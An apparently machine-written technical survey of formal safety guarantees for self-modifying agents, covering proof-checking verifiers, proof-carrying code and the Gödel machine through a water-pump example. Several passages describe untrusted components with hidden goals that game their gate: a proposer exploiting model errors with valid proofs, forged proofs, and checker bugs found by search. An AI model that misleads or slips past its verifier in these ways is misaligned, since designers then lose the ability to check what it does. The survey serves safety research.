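# Formal safety guarantees for self-modifying agents built from untrusted components

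## Self-modifying agents, untrusted parts and kinds of guarantee

A self-modifying agent is one that can change its own program or build its replacement. It may swap one of its parts for unverified code, or let such code decide what it does next. The problem is to work out what anyone can still prove about the whole agent.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) describes a pattern common among software agents built on large language models. A component of the agent, the proposer, suggests an update to the agent (e.g., a code patch, a rewritten prompt or new weights), and an automatic procedure, the gate, accepts or rejects it. The gate may be a test suite, a learned model that scores outputs, or an automated reviewer. A gate that accepts a change only if it comes with a valid formal proof is a verifier. The agent that exists after the change is the successor.

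Most of what researchers know about verifiers comes from theorems, so the exact wording of those theorems matters a lot. A proof that a rewrite will not lower an agent's score is easy to mistake for a proof that the rewrite will do no harm.

### Agents, environments and scores

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) defines the usual terms in a way that covers self-modification. An agent and its environment take turns. The agent picks an action, and the environment returns a percept, which is whatever the agent observes. The history is the record of actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that maps each possible history to a next action, and mathematically the policy is the agent. The agent's belief represents the environment by assigning a probability to each percept, given the history and the latest action. A utility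 function gives each history a number between 0 and 1. The agent's total utility is the sum of these numbers over time, with later steps counting for less, and expected utility is the probability-weighted average of that total.

A small example is a controller for the pump that fills a water tank above a workshop. Every morning it reads the level gauge and chooses the program that the pump will follow that day. The day's utility is the fraction of the tank that is full in the evening. The installed program always fills the tank halfway and scores 0.5. A search procedure has produced two replacements, Careful and Bold. Careful always fills the tank to three quarters and scores 0.75. Bold fills the tank completely with probability 0.9. Otherwise it overshoots, water floods the workshop, and an emergency drain leaves the tank empty. Bold's expected utility is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

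Everitt and colleagues model self-modification as part of an agent's actions. One part of each action affects the world, and another specifies the policy for the next step. An agent that does not modify itself specifies its current policy again. This definition covers a robot that patches its own code at a terminal, and also a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer. It excludes ordinary learning algorithms, which change their estimates as data arrive but follow one fixed rule from histories to actions.

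Expected utility depends on the agent's belief, so a theorem about expected utility is primarily about that belief. If Bold in fact overshoots every other day, the figure of 0.9 is wrong even though the arithmetic is right. The utility function also measures only what its author included. The pump's utility function measures water in the tank, so a flood lowers utility only because the tank ends the day empty.

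### Why a part may be untrusted

A component is untrusted if the designer assumes nothing about its behaviour except the form of its output. Calling it untrusted doesn't mean the designer suspects it of being faulty or hostile. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014), for example, Fallenstein and Soares build an agent around a proposer they call "intelligent but not fully trusted", and they rely on it for all the agent's good ideas.

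Search is probably the most common source of untrusted parts. In *Embedded Agency*, an informal survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) observe that it is easier to write a program that finds a good translation system than to write one directly. But nobody designed the system that the search finds, and it may be too complex for anyone to analyse.

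Testing gives only limited assurance that a program is safe. Demski and Garrabrant consider a program that should only ever print 1, where a single 0 is a catastrophe. If no one can understand its code, the designer can only run it and watch. Among programs of a given length that eventually print a 0, the longest time before the first 0 is a form of the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. So whatever computable testing period the designer sets for each length, at every sufficiently great length some program will print its first 0 only after testing ends. They add that the average case is no better, because dividing by the number of programs of that length still leaves a quantity that outgrows every computable function. This argument seems weaker, because a few extreme programs account for nearly all of that average, and the typical program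 may well print a 0 early. However, a designer who wants certainty about one particular program cannot rely on the typical case.

A part may also work towards a goal other than the agent's. Demski and Garrabrant use the term "subsystem alignment" for the task of preventing this. Suppose an agent that builds houses hands the stairs to a subsystem. If stairs are the subsystem's only goal, it may spoil the house to improve them. If it has the full goal of building houses, the agent contains a second house-builder and has saved no work. If it is rewarded for satisfying the wider agent, it has a reason to produce convincing reports about stairs. Searching for programs to use as parts makes the problem worse, because a rich enough space of programs contains some that themselves search for ways to reach a goal. The outer search keeps such a program because it did well on the cases tried, but a program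 with a different goal could also do well on them, perhaps only until the testing stops.

The support for this last possibility is mainly argument and analogy. Evolution, for example, selected organisms for reproduction, but they want many other things. This is enough reason to take hidden aims seriously, though we can't estimate from it how often they arise. A proof that assumes nothing about the part doesn't depend on that frequency, because it holds whether the part is excellent, broken or hostile.

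### Theories, proofs and checkers

A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that a mechanical procedure must be able to decide whether a statement is an axiom and whether a step follows a rule. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a rule. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but a checker can verify one by going down the list, without understanding the subject or trusting the author.

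Proofs about an agent need axioms that describe it. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) presents a design for an agent that rewrites itself once it has found a proof that the rewrite is useful. The axioms must cover how the hardware changes from one cycle to the next, the initial program, what is known of the environment, rewards and costs, and the utility function. One sample axiom states that a 64-bit instruction pointer goes up by one each cycle unless it would overflow or a jump is due. With similar axioms for the pump, we can derive a score of 0.9 for Bold and 0.5 for the installed program. Arithmetic gives 0.9 ≥ 0.5, and substitution then proves that Bold scores at least as well as the installed program. A proof does not always need the two values. In Schmidhuber's example, a change that doubles the speed of a subroutine and takes negligible time to make may be provably worthwhile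 whatever its exact utility.

Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, which makes it possible to run untrusted code safely. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996), an operating system's kernel publishes a safety policy, and an outside program arrives with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) applies the method to a hand-optimized assembly routine that sums the integers in a list. The receiver has to trust its own small checker and the soundness of its policy, but not the producer. If someone tampers with the code or the proof, the check usually fails, and if it still succeeds, the altered code also obeys the policy.

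The guarantee then depends on the theory in which the proof is written. A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, so a verifier that used one could accept any change. A theory is sound if all its theorems are true. Soundness implies consistency, since a statement and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent theory may be unsound. For example, if the designer of the pump mistakenly includes the axiom that Bold never overshoots, the theory may remain consistent, but it proves that Bold scores 1, which is false.

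A consistent theory can have a false axiom even in pure arithmetic, where no measurement is involved. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy formulates it, states that a consistent theory F containing elementary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Such a theory therefore remains consistent when we add the false axiom "F is inconsistent", because any contradiction would amount to a proof in F that F is consistent.

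The distinction between consistency and soundness matters for agents that act on proofs. Fallenstein and Soares say explicitly that confidence in their agent depends on believing that the theorems of its theory are true. Schmidhuber's main optimality theorem assumes only consistency, which appears to be too weak. A consistent theory with a false axiom could prove that a damaging rewrite is useful, and the machine would carry it out. Such a machine needs a theory that is sound, at least for the statements on which it acts.

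The theory also can't provide that assurance itself, because proving its own soundness would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for any consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic. This is a minor problem for a human designer, since mathematicians generally accept ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, without such a proof. It is a much more serious problem for an agent that has to vouch for a successor using the same theory, because of Löb's theorem, a close relative of Gödel's.

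### Improvement, optimality and safety

The verifier establishes only the statement the designer specified, even if the theory is sound and the checker is correct. Such statements fall into three kinds.

An improvement guarantee is a proof that a change scores at least as well as a stated alternative. The alternative is often the fallback policy, the agent's default behaviour when it accepts no proposal. For the pump, the proof could show that loading Bold has at least as much expected utility as keeping the installed program.

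An optimality guarantee is a proof that no alternative in a stated class does better, either immediately or in the limit. An example is "None of the three programs has higher expected utility than Bold."

A safety guarantee is a proof that a specified harm never happens, or happens with at most a stated probability. For example, one could ask for a proof that the workshop floods on any given day with probability at most 0.01.

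| Program | Expected utility per day | At least as good as the installed program | Best of the three | Flood probability at most 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed | 0.5 | true | false | true |
| Careful | 0.75 | true | false | true |
| Bold | 0.9 | true | true | false |

Bold is optimal and an improvement, but it fails the safety test, the only test that covers flooding. Careful is safe and an improvement, but not optimal. The best of the three programs must score at least as well as the installed one, since the installed one is among the three. But neither score test limits how often a program floods the workshop.

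In Schmidhuber's theorem, an accepted rewrite is globally optimal in the sense that switching to it now has higher utility than waiting for the machine's own proof search to produce another rewrite later. The comparison covers only rewrites that this search might still find. The theorem can therefore hold even if a far better program exists that the search would never reach.

Safety guarantees are also limited, because a program can be safe without being useful. Necula's proof establishes that the list-adding routine reads only permitted memory and returns an integer, but a routine that ignored the list and always returned 0 would also satisfy that policy. The proof alone therefore gives no reason to install the routine, though for many purposes it is right to use the proof to guard against harm and ordinary testing to check usefulness.

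Proving that an agent improves on a harmless fallback shows that the agent is harmless only if its utility function weighs the harm heavily enough to rule out trading it for other gains. Fallenstein and Soares suggest "do nothing" as a fallback that is unlikely to destroy the world, and they see the resulting guarantee as the "almost certainly not destructive" half of a goal set by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. The pump example shows why the weighting matters. Its installed program never floods anything, but Bold, which provably improves on it, floods the workshop one day in ten on average.

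A bound on the risk of one decision may be worth little over a long run of them. If Bold's overshoots are independent from day to day, a 10 per cent daily chance of a flood becomes a chance of about 65 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of at least one flood in ten days. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) considers a gate that faces an endless series of proposed changes, and sets two conditions. The probabilities of accepting an unsafe change must add up to a finite sum, which leaves a positive chance that the gate never accepts one. The probabilities of accepting a good change must add up to infinity, so that improvement continues. A gate that accepts an unsafe change with probability 0.01 at every step violates the first condition. If that probability starts at 0.01 and halves at each step, the total stays below 0.02, but the gate must still accept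 enough good changes to meet the second condition.

### Claims about every program

Theorems about untrusted parts often allow the part to be arbitrarily complex, meaning that the claim holds for every program that could fill the slot. Fallenstein and Soares, who call the proposer a suggester, prove that for every suggester and every observation, the agent's action has at least the expected utility of the fallback action. The argument doesn't depend on the suggester's size, origin or aims. Either the agent took the fallback action, in which case the two expected utilities are equal, or it took an action that came with a valid proof of the inequality. Testing a thousand suggesters would directly establish the claim only for the cases tested.

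The theorem covers only programs of the right type. Fallenstein and Soares define the suggester as a deterministic algorithm that returns either an error value or an action with a proof. A component that runs forever or overwrites the checker's memory falls outside the theorem, however short its code. An engineer would have to impose a time limit and isolate the component before the theorem applied to it.

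It also matters whether a guarantee covers every optimal policy or only some. Everitt and colleagues note that Hibbard had earlier shown that an optimal policy that does not modify itself exists. They define value functions for which all optimal policies are essentially non-modifying, and argue that this result is more relevant to safety. If several policies tie for the best score, an agent may follow any of them, so the existence of one harmless optimal policy does not ensure that the agent will follow it.

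Claims about gates can take the same form. Moser and colleagues call a gate sound if it never accepts a candidate that fails to improve on the current program, and complete if it never rejects one that does improve on it. Both definitions cover every pair of a current program and a candidate. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a gate that rejects everything is sound, but an agent with such a gate keeps its first program forever.

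## A trusted proof checker around an untrusted proposer

The suggester-verifier architecture of Fallenstein and Soares lets an agent use suggestions from a program that nobody has analysed. This program, the proposer, is complicated. It searches for good actions and writes proofs about them, and a short program checks the proofs. The designer has to understand the checker but not the proposer. The Gödel machine has almost the same structure.

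### One decision, step by step

The model covers a single decision, in which the agent makes one observation *o* and takes one action *a*, each from a finite set. An action includes the agent's internal state afterwards, so rewriting its own code is one of the available actions.

The designer supplies the proposer, a fallback policy that returns a default action fallback(*o*) for every observation, and a formal theory T, such as ZFC. The designer also defines a function EU, where EU(*o*, *a*) is the expected utility, between 0 and 1, of taking action *a* after observing *o*. This function contains essentially everything the agent assumes about its environment. The agent never has to calculate EU, because a proof needs only its definition, so EU could be something no computer could calculate in time, such as an average over all the weather of the next century.

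A decision then runs as follows:

1. The agent observes *o*.
2. It runs the proposer on *o*. The proposer returns either an error value or an action *a* together with a formal proof.
3. The checker tests whether this is a valid proof in T of the target theorem, EU(*o*, *a*) ≥ EU(*o*, fallback(*o*)).
4. If it is, the agent takes action *a*. Otherwise it takes fallback(*o*).

*Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* (Kumar and Fallenstein, 2017), a talk about implementing this design, reduces it to three lines of pseudocode. Another version of the talk lists a separate step in which the agent checks that the theorem has the correct form. Without that step, a proposer could get any action accepted by attaching a valid proof of an irrelevant theorem, such as 2 + 2 = 4.

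As the previous section explained, the agent does at least as well as its fallback, whatever the proposer is, because it takes either the fallback or an action with a valid proof of the inequality. The second case relies on T's theorems being true. The guarantee holds for each observation, and therefore for any weighted average over observations.

The proof checker enforces only a minimum standard. A proposer can return the error value every time, leaving the agent with its fallback, or submit the weakest action it can prove acceptable. Goertzel's goal also asked for an AI that is "probably beneficial". Fallenstein and Soares leave that to the proposer, so the designer has to choose one that seems likely to propose good actions.

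### Three mornings at the pump

In the pump example, the fallback is to keep the installed program, which fills the tank halfway and scores 0.50. Suppose the proposer submits three new programs over three mornings. The first, Early, starts the pump a little sooner and always fills the tank to 55 per cent. The second, Opaque, consists of thousands of interacting rules found by a search. It would fill the tank to 90 per cent, but the proposer cannot find a proof of this. The third, Dud, fills the tank to 30 per cent, and the proposer attaches a forged proof in which one line derives 0.30 ≥ 0.50 from the rules of arithmetic.

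| Proposal | Expected utility | Proof | Agent's choice | Expected utility obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.55 | valid | Early | 0.55 |
| Opaque | 0.90 | none found | fallback | 0.50 |
| Dud | 0.30 | forged | fallback | 0.50 |

Dud fails because a false inequality has no valid proof in a sound theory. Any fake proof of one therefore contains at least one line that no rule permits, so the checker rejects the proof.

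The agent gives up 0.40 by rejecting Opaque. A proof may exist that the proposer had no time to find, or T may not settle the question, but the agent rejects the program in either case. In the terms of the previous section, the gate is sound but not complete. An agent that accepted all three programs would have averaged about 0.58 over these mornings, compared with about 0.52 for the cautious agent. The checker keeps the agent from falling below 0.50 on any morning, but sometimes this lowers its average.

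### What the designer still has to trust

Fallenstein and Soares state one condition for believing the guarantee, which is that the theorems of T are true. Their proposer and checker are mathematical objects, however, and a physical agent needs several further conditions. The full list is probably this:

- The checker must reject every invalid proof. One bug may be enough to defeat it, since a hostile proposer can search for exactly the proof that triggers the bug.
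- The theory T must be sound, at least for target theorems.
- The definition of EU must describe the environment correctly and give enough weight to what the designer cares about.
- The fallback must be acceptable, because the theorem only compares other actions with it. "Do nothing" is a harmless default for a program that plays chess, but not for one that is steering a car.
- The hardware must run the checker as written and then carry out the action that the checker approved.
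- The proposer must affect the world only through its output. A real program also uses time, memory and electricity, and if it has a network connection, it can do harm before it submits any action.

The time limit on the proposer must be short as well as finite. Suppose the proposer runs until noon and returns an error. The agent then loads the installed program, and by evening the tank is only a quarter full, whereas an agent with no proposer would have filled it halfway. The theorem still holds, because it compares the actions available once the proposer has finished.

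Fallenstein and Soares allow for some physical failure in the part of their model that deals with self-modification. They assign a probability to the boundary between agent and environment breaking down, in which case the agent's policy no longer determines what it does next. The expected utility calculation then includes this failure, but the designer still has to supply the right probability.

Building even a toy version is a lot of work. Kumar and Fallenstein chose to design a self-improving agent for Botworld, a simulated grid whose robots can build, inspect, destroy and reprogram one another. By 2017 they had a formal description of Botworld and a design for the agent, but only a partial proof that the agent's code was correct. They estimated that the agent would take about four person-years, on top of the more than 25 that had gone into the underlying tools.

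Even with a small checker, the project as a whole was not small. The proposer was hard to run because its code had to be spliced into the agent's program, since a verified way to run code that arrives during execution was still a research problem. *Cakes That Bake Cakes* (Sewell, Myreen and colleagues, 2023) later presented a verified run-time environment that supports such code, which should remove much of this difficulty. The proofs were also an obstacle. Each one had to include definitions of Botworld, the utility function and much else, and the time the proof library needed grew faster than the number of definitions.

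### A hostile proposer with valid proofs

EU is probably the hardest item on the list to get right, and a proposer can exploit its mistakes without forging anything.

Suppose the model behind EU relates the pump's speed to the water level but leaves out the pressure in the inlet pipe. A fourth program, Surge, runs the pump in short bursts at full speed. According to the model, it fills the tank to 60 per cent. In reality the bursts split the pipe, most of the water runs out, and the tank ends the day 5 per cent full. The proposer submits Surge with a valid proof that 0.60 ≥ 0.50, and the agent loads it. The true value is 0.05, whereas the fallback would have given 0.50. The theorem still holds, because it concerns EU, and EU(*o*, Surge) is 0.60.

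The proposer's motives matter a great deal once the model contains an error. If a thousand programs have valid proofs and only Surge breaks the pipe, a proposer that picks at random would choose Surge about once in a thousand mornings, while a hostile one that knows about the pipe would choose it on the first morning. A proposer without hostile motives would also have chosen Surge if it picked the program with the highest score and the model had scored Surge at 0.95, above all the others.

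We can calculate how much protection an imperfect model gives. Let V(*o*, *a*) be the true expected utility, and suppose that EU never differs from V by more than some number ε. For any action *a* that the checker accepts,

V(*o*, *a*) ≥ EU(*o*, *a*) − ε ≥ EU(*o*, fallback(*o*)) − ε ≥ V(*o*, fallback(*o*)) − 2ε.

If the model is never wrong by more than 0.02, the agent loses at most 0.04 compared with its fallback, whatever the proposer does. For Surge the error is 0.55, so the bound falls below zero and guarantees nothing. The error limit ε must hold for every action the proposer could submit, including strange ones nobody has tried, so a model that is accurate only on average or only for familiar actions isn't enough.

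### Strengthening the target theorem

A natural reply is that the target theorem is too weak. Kumar and Fallenstein describe the inequality as only approximately a statement that the action is safe. Their examples of stronger requirements are a proof that a certain robot will not be destroyed and a minimum utility that the agent can raise over time. Adopting a stronger requirement need not change the architecture, because the checker only has to compare the proof's last line with a different sentence.

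To block Bold, the program from the previous section that floods the workshop one day in ten, the designer can add a clause to the target theorem requiring that the workshop flood with probability at most 0.01. Bold then has no valid proof. This works because the model includes floods, and only the utility function gives them too little weight. The stronger theorem does not constrain the installed program, which the agent falls back on without any check, so the designer must prove separately that this program also satisfies the clause.

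Requiring a stronger theorem can correct what the designer asked for, but it fails against Surge because the model is missing a fact about how pipes break. If the model has no variable for the state of the pipe, nobody can write the clause "the pipe stays intact". If it has that variable but no link between pressure and damage, the clause may be provable for every program, including Surge.

The designer could instead require an action to beat the fallback by a safety margin of 0.10. This rejects Early, which is harmless, and accepts Surge. A margin of 2ε would guarantee that every accepted action is truly at least as good as the fallback. With an error as large as Surge's, that margin would be 1.10. No score exceeds 1, so the agent would never change anything.

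Requiring proof of the inequality under each of several models seems more promising. If one of them includes a pipe that splits under pressure, Surge fails the check. The guarantee holds if at least one model in the set is accurate, and nobody has to know which. But whoever chooses the set must think of weak pipes, and every added model makes it harder to prove good actions acceptable.

Kumar and Fallenstein end their talk with "Specifications Needed!", and they call proofs about AI systems premature while specifications remain unclear. This seems right for cases like Bold. But for Surge, the designer could know exactly what to specify and still be unable to check it without a better model.

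### Proof-carrying code and small kernels

In the 1990s, Necula and Lee tested this division of labour by using proof-carrying code for packet filters, small programs that select which network packets an application receives. Each filter's proof had to be validated only once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds. The filter then ran inside the operating system's kernel without further checks, and faster than filters built with competing methods. The main practical difficulty was generating the proofs, which the code's supplier had to do.

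Necula explains how the receiver ensures that the proof applies to the submitted code and the receiver's own policy. The receiver publishes this policy, which specifies the permitted operations, the condition each must meet, and the rules for calling the program and returning from it. A verification-condition generator then turns the submitted code into a single logical formula. If the formula is provable, the code obeys the policy. The supplier derives the formula to prove it, and the receiver derives it again so that the supplier cannot substitute an easier one.

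The supplier also provides loop invariants, which are statements that hold on every iteration of a loop. A wrong invariant cannot make unsafe code pass. The supplier may add run-time checks if these make the proof easier to find. A proposer could do the same with its actions by submitting a slightly clumsier program whose properties it can prove. Necula's theorem covers the program's memory use and final result, but not whether the program finishes.

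The larger these tools are, the more the receiver has to trust. Appel (2001) points out in *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* that one implementation of the generator had 23,000 lines of C, and that a bug in it would lead people to prove and check the wrong formula. He removes the generator and instead defines the effect of each machine instruction directly in logic, which took about 1,600 lines for a large part of the Sparc instruction set. A program counts as safe if every state it can reach has a permitted next step.

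Many theorem provers rely on a similarly small core, called a kernel. In *CakeML*, Kumar describes a design in which only the kernel can construct theorems, so every other tool must call the kernel's basic operations to produce one. A faulty tool may waste time or run forever, but it can't produce a false theorem.

*Formal Verification the Ultimate Fitness Function* describes a more recent system that comes very close to an untrusted proposer with a verifier. The system, CryptOpt, uses evolutionary search to find assembly code that performs cryptographic calculations. A formally verified checker establishes that the winning program computes the same mathematical function as the original, so nobody needs to trust the search. Because no checker can decide equivalence for every pair of programs, the designers built the checker and the search together so that the checker should accept every correct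 program the search produces. This avoids the kind of loss that the pump's agent suffered with Opaque.

### Checking code and checking the world

These tools reason about things that people designed. A processor's manual states what each instruction does, and engineers built the processor to match. If a real chip had an effect that the formal description left out, a proof about the program would not cover it, just as the pump's proof did not cover the pipe. But 1,600 lines can describe much of a processor fairly completely, while nobody has a comparable description of a workshop, let alone a society.

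Omissions also tend to have opposite consequences. Appel's system treats an instruction missing from the description as illegal, which may inconvenience a compiler writer but cannot make an unsafe program pass. When the designer of EU leaves out an effect, the calculation leaves it out too, so a harmful action may pass. The designer could forbid every action that the model does not cover, but that would not have stopped Surge, because the model appeared to cover it.

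Botworld avoids the problem because its rules are its entire physics, so a proof can include them exactly. Fallenstein and Soares concede that formal logic is not a good tool for reasoning about a physical environment, but they consider it a natural tool for reasoning about the source code of an agent's future versions. The record of proof-carrying code supports the latter view.

For some rewrites, the agent can avoid modelling the world almost entirely by requiring a proof, as CryptOpt's checker does, that the new program computes the same function as the old one. A new pump program would have to send the same commands after the same gauge readings. It would then affect the pipe exactly as the installed program does, however pipes respond to pressure, provided that differences in speed and power use don't matter. This test would reject Surge because it sends different commands, but it would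 also reject Early for the same reason. The agent could therefore acquire a faster version of its installed program but never a better way to fill the tank.

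## The Gödel machine: rewriting only after a proof

Fallenstein and Soares's agent makes one decision, comparing each proposal with a fixed fallback policy. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine makes decisions throughout its lifetime, comparing each proposed rewrite with continuing unchanged. Continuing includes searching for a better rewrite, so the machine's proofs have to cover its own future search. This makes the guarantee stronger but the proofs much harder to find.

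### The parts of the machine

The machine starts with a program p that has two main parts, a solver and a proof searcher. The solver interacts with the environment and earns rewards. It can be any existing learning algorithm, and it need not be shown to be good. The proof searcher runs alongside the solver and looks for a proof that some rewrite of p would be useful. A rewrite can replace any part of p, including the searcher and the procedure that checks proofs. It cannot change a few items that the hardware controls, such as the clock and the store for new inputs.

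The searcher builds proofs from the axioms listed in the first section, which are stored in p. One reward axiom, for example, states that the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1. The environment axioms may specify the environment completely, or state only that it follows some computable probability distribution. Utility is typically the expected sum of rewards over the rest of the machine's life. p can contain a full description of itself because a program can include a routine that prints the whole program.

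To find proofs, the searcher runs small programs called proof techniques. A technique can extend the current proof only through a few fixed instructions, which add an axiom, apply a rule of inference to earlier theorems, or record the observed contents of some part of memory as a theorem. None of these can add a step that the rules forbid, so the finished proof needs no separate check. Another instruction stores a candidate rewrite, which is a program that changes p when run, in a variable called switchprog.

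An instruction called check then decides whether to run the candidate:

1. It tests whether the last theorem in the proof is a target theorem for the current switchprog.
2. Every target theorem contains a time t₁, and check tests whether enough time remains before t₁ to act.
3. If so, it sets a bit called switchbit to 1 and waits until t₁ has passed.
4. It hands control to switchprog.

No other instruction can set the bit or start switchprog.

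### The target theorem

The target theorem compares two futures that differ in a single bit at time t₁:

u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁)]

Here s(t₁) is the state of the machine and Env(t₁) is the state of the environment. The symbol ⊕ means that the switchbit takes the value shown while the rest of the state stays the same. On the left, the machine runs switchprog, and on the right, it keeps p while the searcher continues looking for other rewrites. The function u gives the expected reward from that moment on, so any time the machine spends on searching or rewriting reduces that reward.

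Suppose a machine has 1,000,000 steps left and its solver earns one reward every 10 steps, including the steps used by the searcher. The current switchprog would take 1,000 steps to install a solver that earns a reward every 9 steps, and it would delete the searcher. After switching, the machine would have 999,000 steps left and earn 999,000 / 9 = 111,000 rewards, compared with 100,000 if it kept its present solver to the end.

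These figures don't yet prove the target theorem, because the right-hand side equals 100,000 only if the searcher finds nothing else. Suppose that after another 100,000 steps it would find a rewrite that also takes 1,000 steps to install but earns a reward every 5 steps. By waiting, the machine would earn 10,000 rewards during the search and 179,800 afterwards (899,000 / 5). The target theorem is then false, so a machine with a sound theory would not switch.

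| What the searcher would find if the machine waited | Rewards from waiting | Rewards from switching now | Target theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100,000 | 111,000 | true |
| The 5-step solver, after 100,000 steps | 189,800 | 111,000 | false |
| The 5-step solver, after 950,000 steps | 104,800 | 111,000 | true |

A proof can sometimes cover all later rewrites without predicting any of them. Suppose the axioms imply that no program on this hardware can earn a reward in fewer than 9 steps, and that every rewrite takes at least 1,000 steps. A machine that waits *d* steps before switching then earns at most *d*/10 + (999,000 − *d*)/9 rewards, which is less than 111,000 whenever *d* is greater than zero. Without such a limit, the proof has to establish something about the output of a search through all kinds of programs.

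The comparison changes if the rewrite installs the 9-step solver but keeps the searcher. If the 5-step solver is 100,000 search steps away, the machine would still find it after the switch and would earn 190,711 rewards in total, slightly more than the 189,800 from waiting. The target theorem is now true, but to prove it the machine has to reason about a rewrite that its successor will make based on its own proofs. Löb's theorem obstructs such reasoning, as the next section explains. A related worry is that later self-changes might be destructive. Schmidhuber replies that the utility function counts everything up to the end of the machine's life, so a proof of the target theorem covers all the later changes that the present one makes possible. This is correct, but it doesn't show that the machine can find such a proof.

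Schmidhuber also gives a relaxed target theorem with ≥ in place of >, so a rewrite only has to make things no worse. His example is an agent with an empty fridge at 8 p.m., when the shops close at 8.30. It has no time to work out the best route, but it should be able to prove that it has to set off now and leave the details for later. Small changes like this may often be easier to justify than a complete rewrite.

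### What "globally optimal" means

According to the Global Optimality Theorem, running an accepted switchprog has higher utility than waiting for an alternative. The theorem applies to any utility function the designer can write down formally, assuming the axioms are consistent.

The proof is short. The machine can either run the current switchprog or keep searching, and searching further includes every alternative the searcher might still produce. If waiting for one of them were better, the machine could not have proved that switching now is better.

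The theorem therefore adds little to the target theorem, because it amounts to the claim that whatever the machine has proved about switching is true. The result depends mostly on the choice of the target theorem's right-hand side, which prevents the machine from taking the first small improvement when the searcher is about to find a large one.

Schmidhuber describes an accepted rewrite as the best of all relevant self-changes, but only relative to the machine's resources and its initial search strategy. In the last row of the table, the machine correctly installs the 9-step solver and earns 111,000 rewards, but it would have earned 199,800 if it had started with the 5-step solver. A slower searcher makes waiting for a better rewrite less worthwhile, so more rewrites can count as globally optimal. If the searcher would never find anything else, any rewrite that beats the current solver qualifies.

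The theorem also doesn't ensure that the machine remains able to improve. Schmidhuber notes that if the best plan is to repeat one simple action forever, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. This is the right choice if the axioms about the environment are true, but if they are false, the machine has deleted the part that could have proposed a correction.

### When consistency is enough

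In the first section, consistency seemed too weak an assumption because a consistent theory can prove false statements. Whether this affects a Gödel machine depends on what its target theorem is about.

Consistency is enough when the axioms describe the world correctly and a finite calculation from them would settle the comparison. In the example, if the environment axioms fix every response, the theory can in principle calculate both futures through all 1,000,000 steps. If waiting were better, the theory would prove it, and a consistent theory could not also prove the opposite.

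An unlimited life removes this protection. Suppose the machine uses the first section's example of a consistent theory with a false axiom, a theory F plus the statement "F is inconsistent". It will earn a total reward of 1 if it carries on, but the environment offers 2 for a contradiction in F if the machine immediately gives up its solver and does nothing but search for one. The theory proves that a contradiction exists, so it proves that the search will succeed and earn more than carrying on. The machine switches, but F is actually consistent, so it searches for ever and earns nothing. No finite calculation exposes the error, because a contradiction might always turn up later.

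A false axiom about the physical world can do similar damage over a short lifetime. If the new solver actually needs 12 steps per reward instead of 9, the machine earns 83,250 rewards after switching, 16,750 fewer than if it had kept the old solver. This may happen even if the axioms are consistent. To rule out such cases, the machine needs a theory that is sound, at least for target theorems.

Observations can make a consistent theory inconsistent. If an axiom implies that a certain input bit will be 1 and the machine reads a 0, it can record the 0 as a theorem. Its theory then contains a contradiction, from which it can prove a target theorem for any switchprog. Schmidhuber points out that predictions with a probability below 1 need not cause contradictions when they fail. He suggests that a realistic machine should treat its own hardware as probabilistic too, since all physical hardware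 makes errors. Probabilistic axioms should prevent most contradictions of this kind, but an axiom with a badly wrong probability can still support a false target theorem.

### Searching for the proof

The optimality theorem holds for any proof searcher. Schmidhuber proposes one called Bias-Optimal Proof Search (BIOPS). A searcher that listed all proofs in order of length would need time exponential in the length of the proof it had to find. BIOPS instead runs proof techniques, and a short technique can produce a very long proof.

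Each technique w has a probability P(w), set in advance. If the programming language has K instructions, P(w) can be K^(−*l*), where *l* is the number of instructions in w. The search proceeds in phases *i* = 1, 2, 3 and so on. In phase *i*, it runs each technique whose probability is at least 2^(−*i*) for at most 2^*i* × P(w) steps, then erases that technique's temporary results.

Suppose some technique w finds the proof in f(*k*) steps, where *k* measures the difficulty of the task. BIOPS gives w enough time in the first phase *i* for which 2^*i* is at least f(*k*)/P(w). Since the probabilities of all techniques sum to at most 1, phase *i* takes at most 2^*i* steps, and all phases through phase *i* take less than 4f(*k*)/P(w) steps in total. The factor 1/P(w) doesn't depend on *k*, so Schmidhuber writes the bound as O(f(*k*)). In this notation, which ignores constant factors, BIOPS is as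 fast as the best technique.

However, the constant factor can be enormous. Suppose a language has 16 instructions, a technique needs 1,000 steps, and a processor runs a billion steps per second. If the technique is 10 instructions long, 1/P(w) is 16¹⁰, or about 10¹², and f(*k*)/P(w) steps take about 13 days. If it is 20 instructions long, they take about 38 billion years, even though both searches have the same O() bound.

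Schmidhuber criticizes earlier universal search methods for the same weakness and says their constant slowdowns are typically far more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰. He answers that a Gödel machine can reduce the constant by rewriting its own searcher. But the original searcher has to find the proof for that first rewrite at its original speed, and within the machine's lifetime. He leaves open the practical question of which useful theorems a designer should add as axioms so that the searcher doesn't have to prove them. By the figures above, a theorem that shortened the technique from 20 instructions to 10 would cut the search from billions of years to days. Every added statement must be true, though, or the machine may act on a false proof.

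### Improvements that the machine ignores

A Gödel machine passes up every improvement that it cannot prove useful, as the pump's agent did when it rejected Opaque. Unlimited time would not solve this problem, because Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that any consistent theory of the required kind leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber concedes that one can construct environments and utility functions for which the machine never proves any target theorem.

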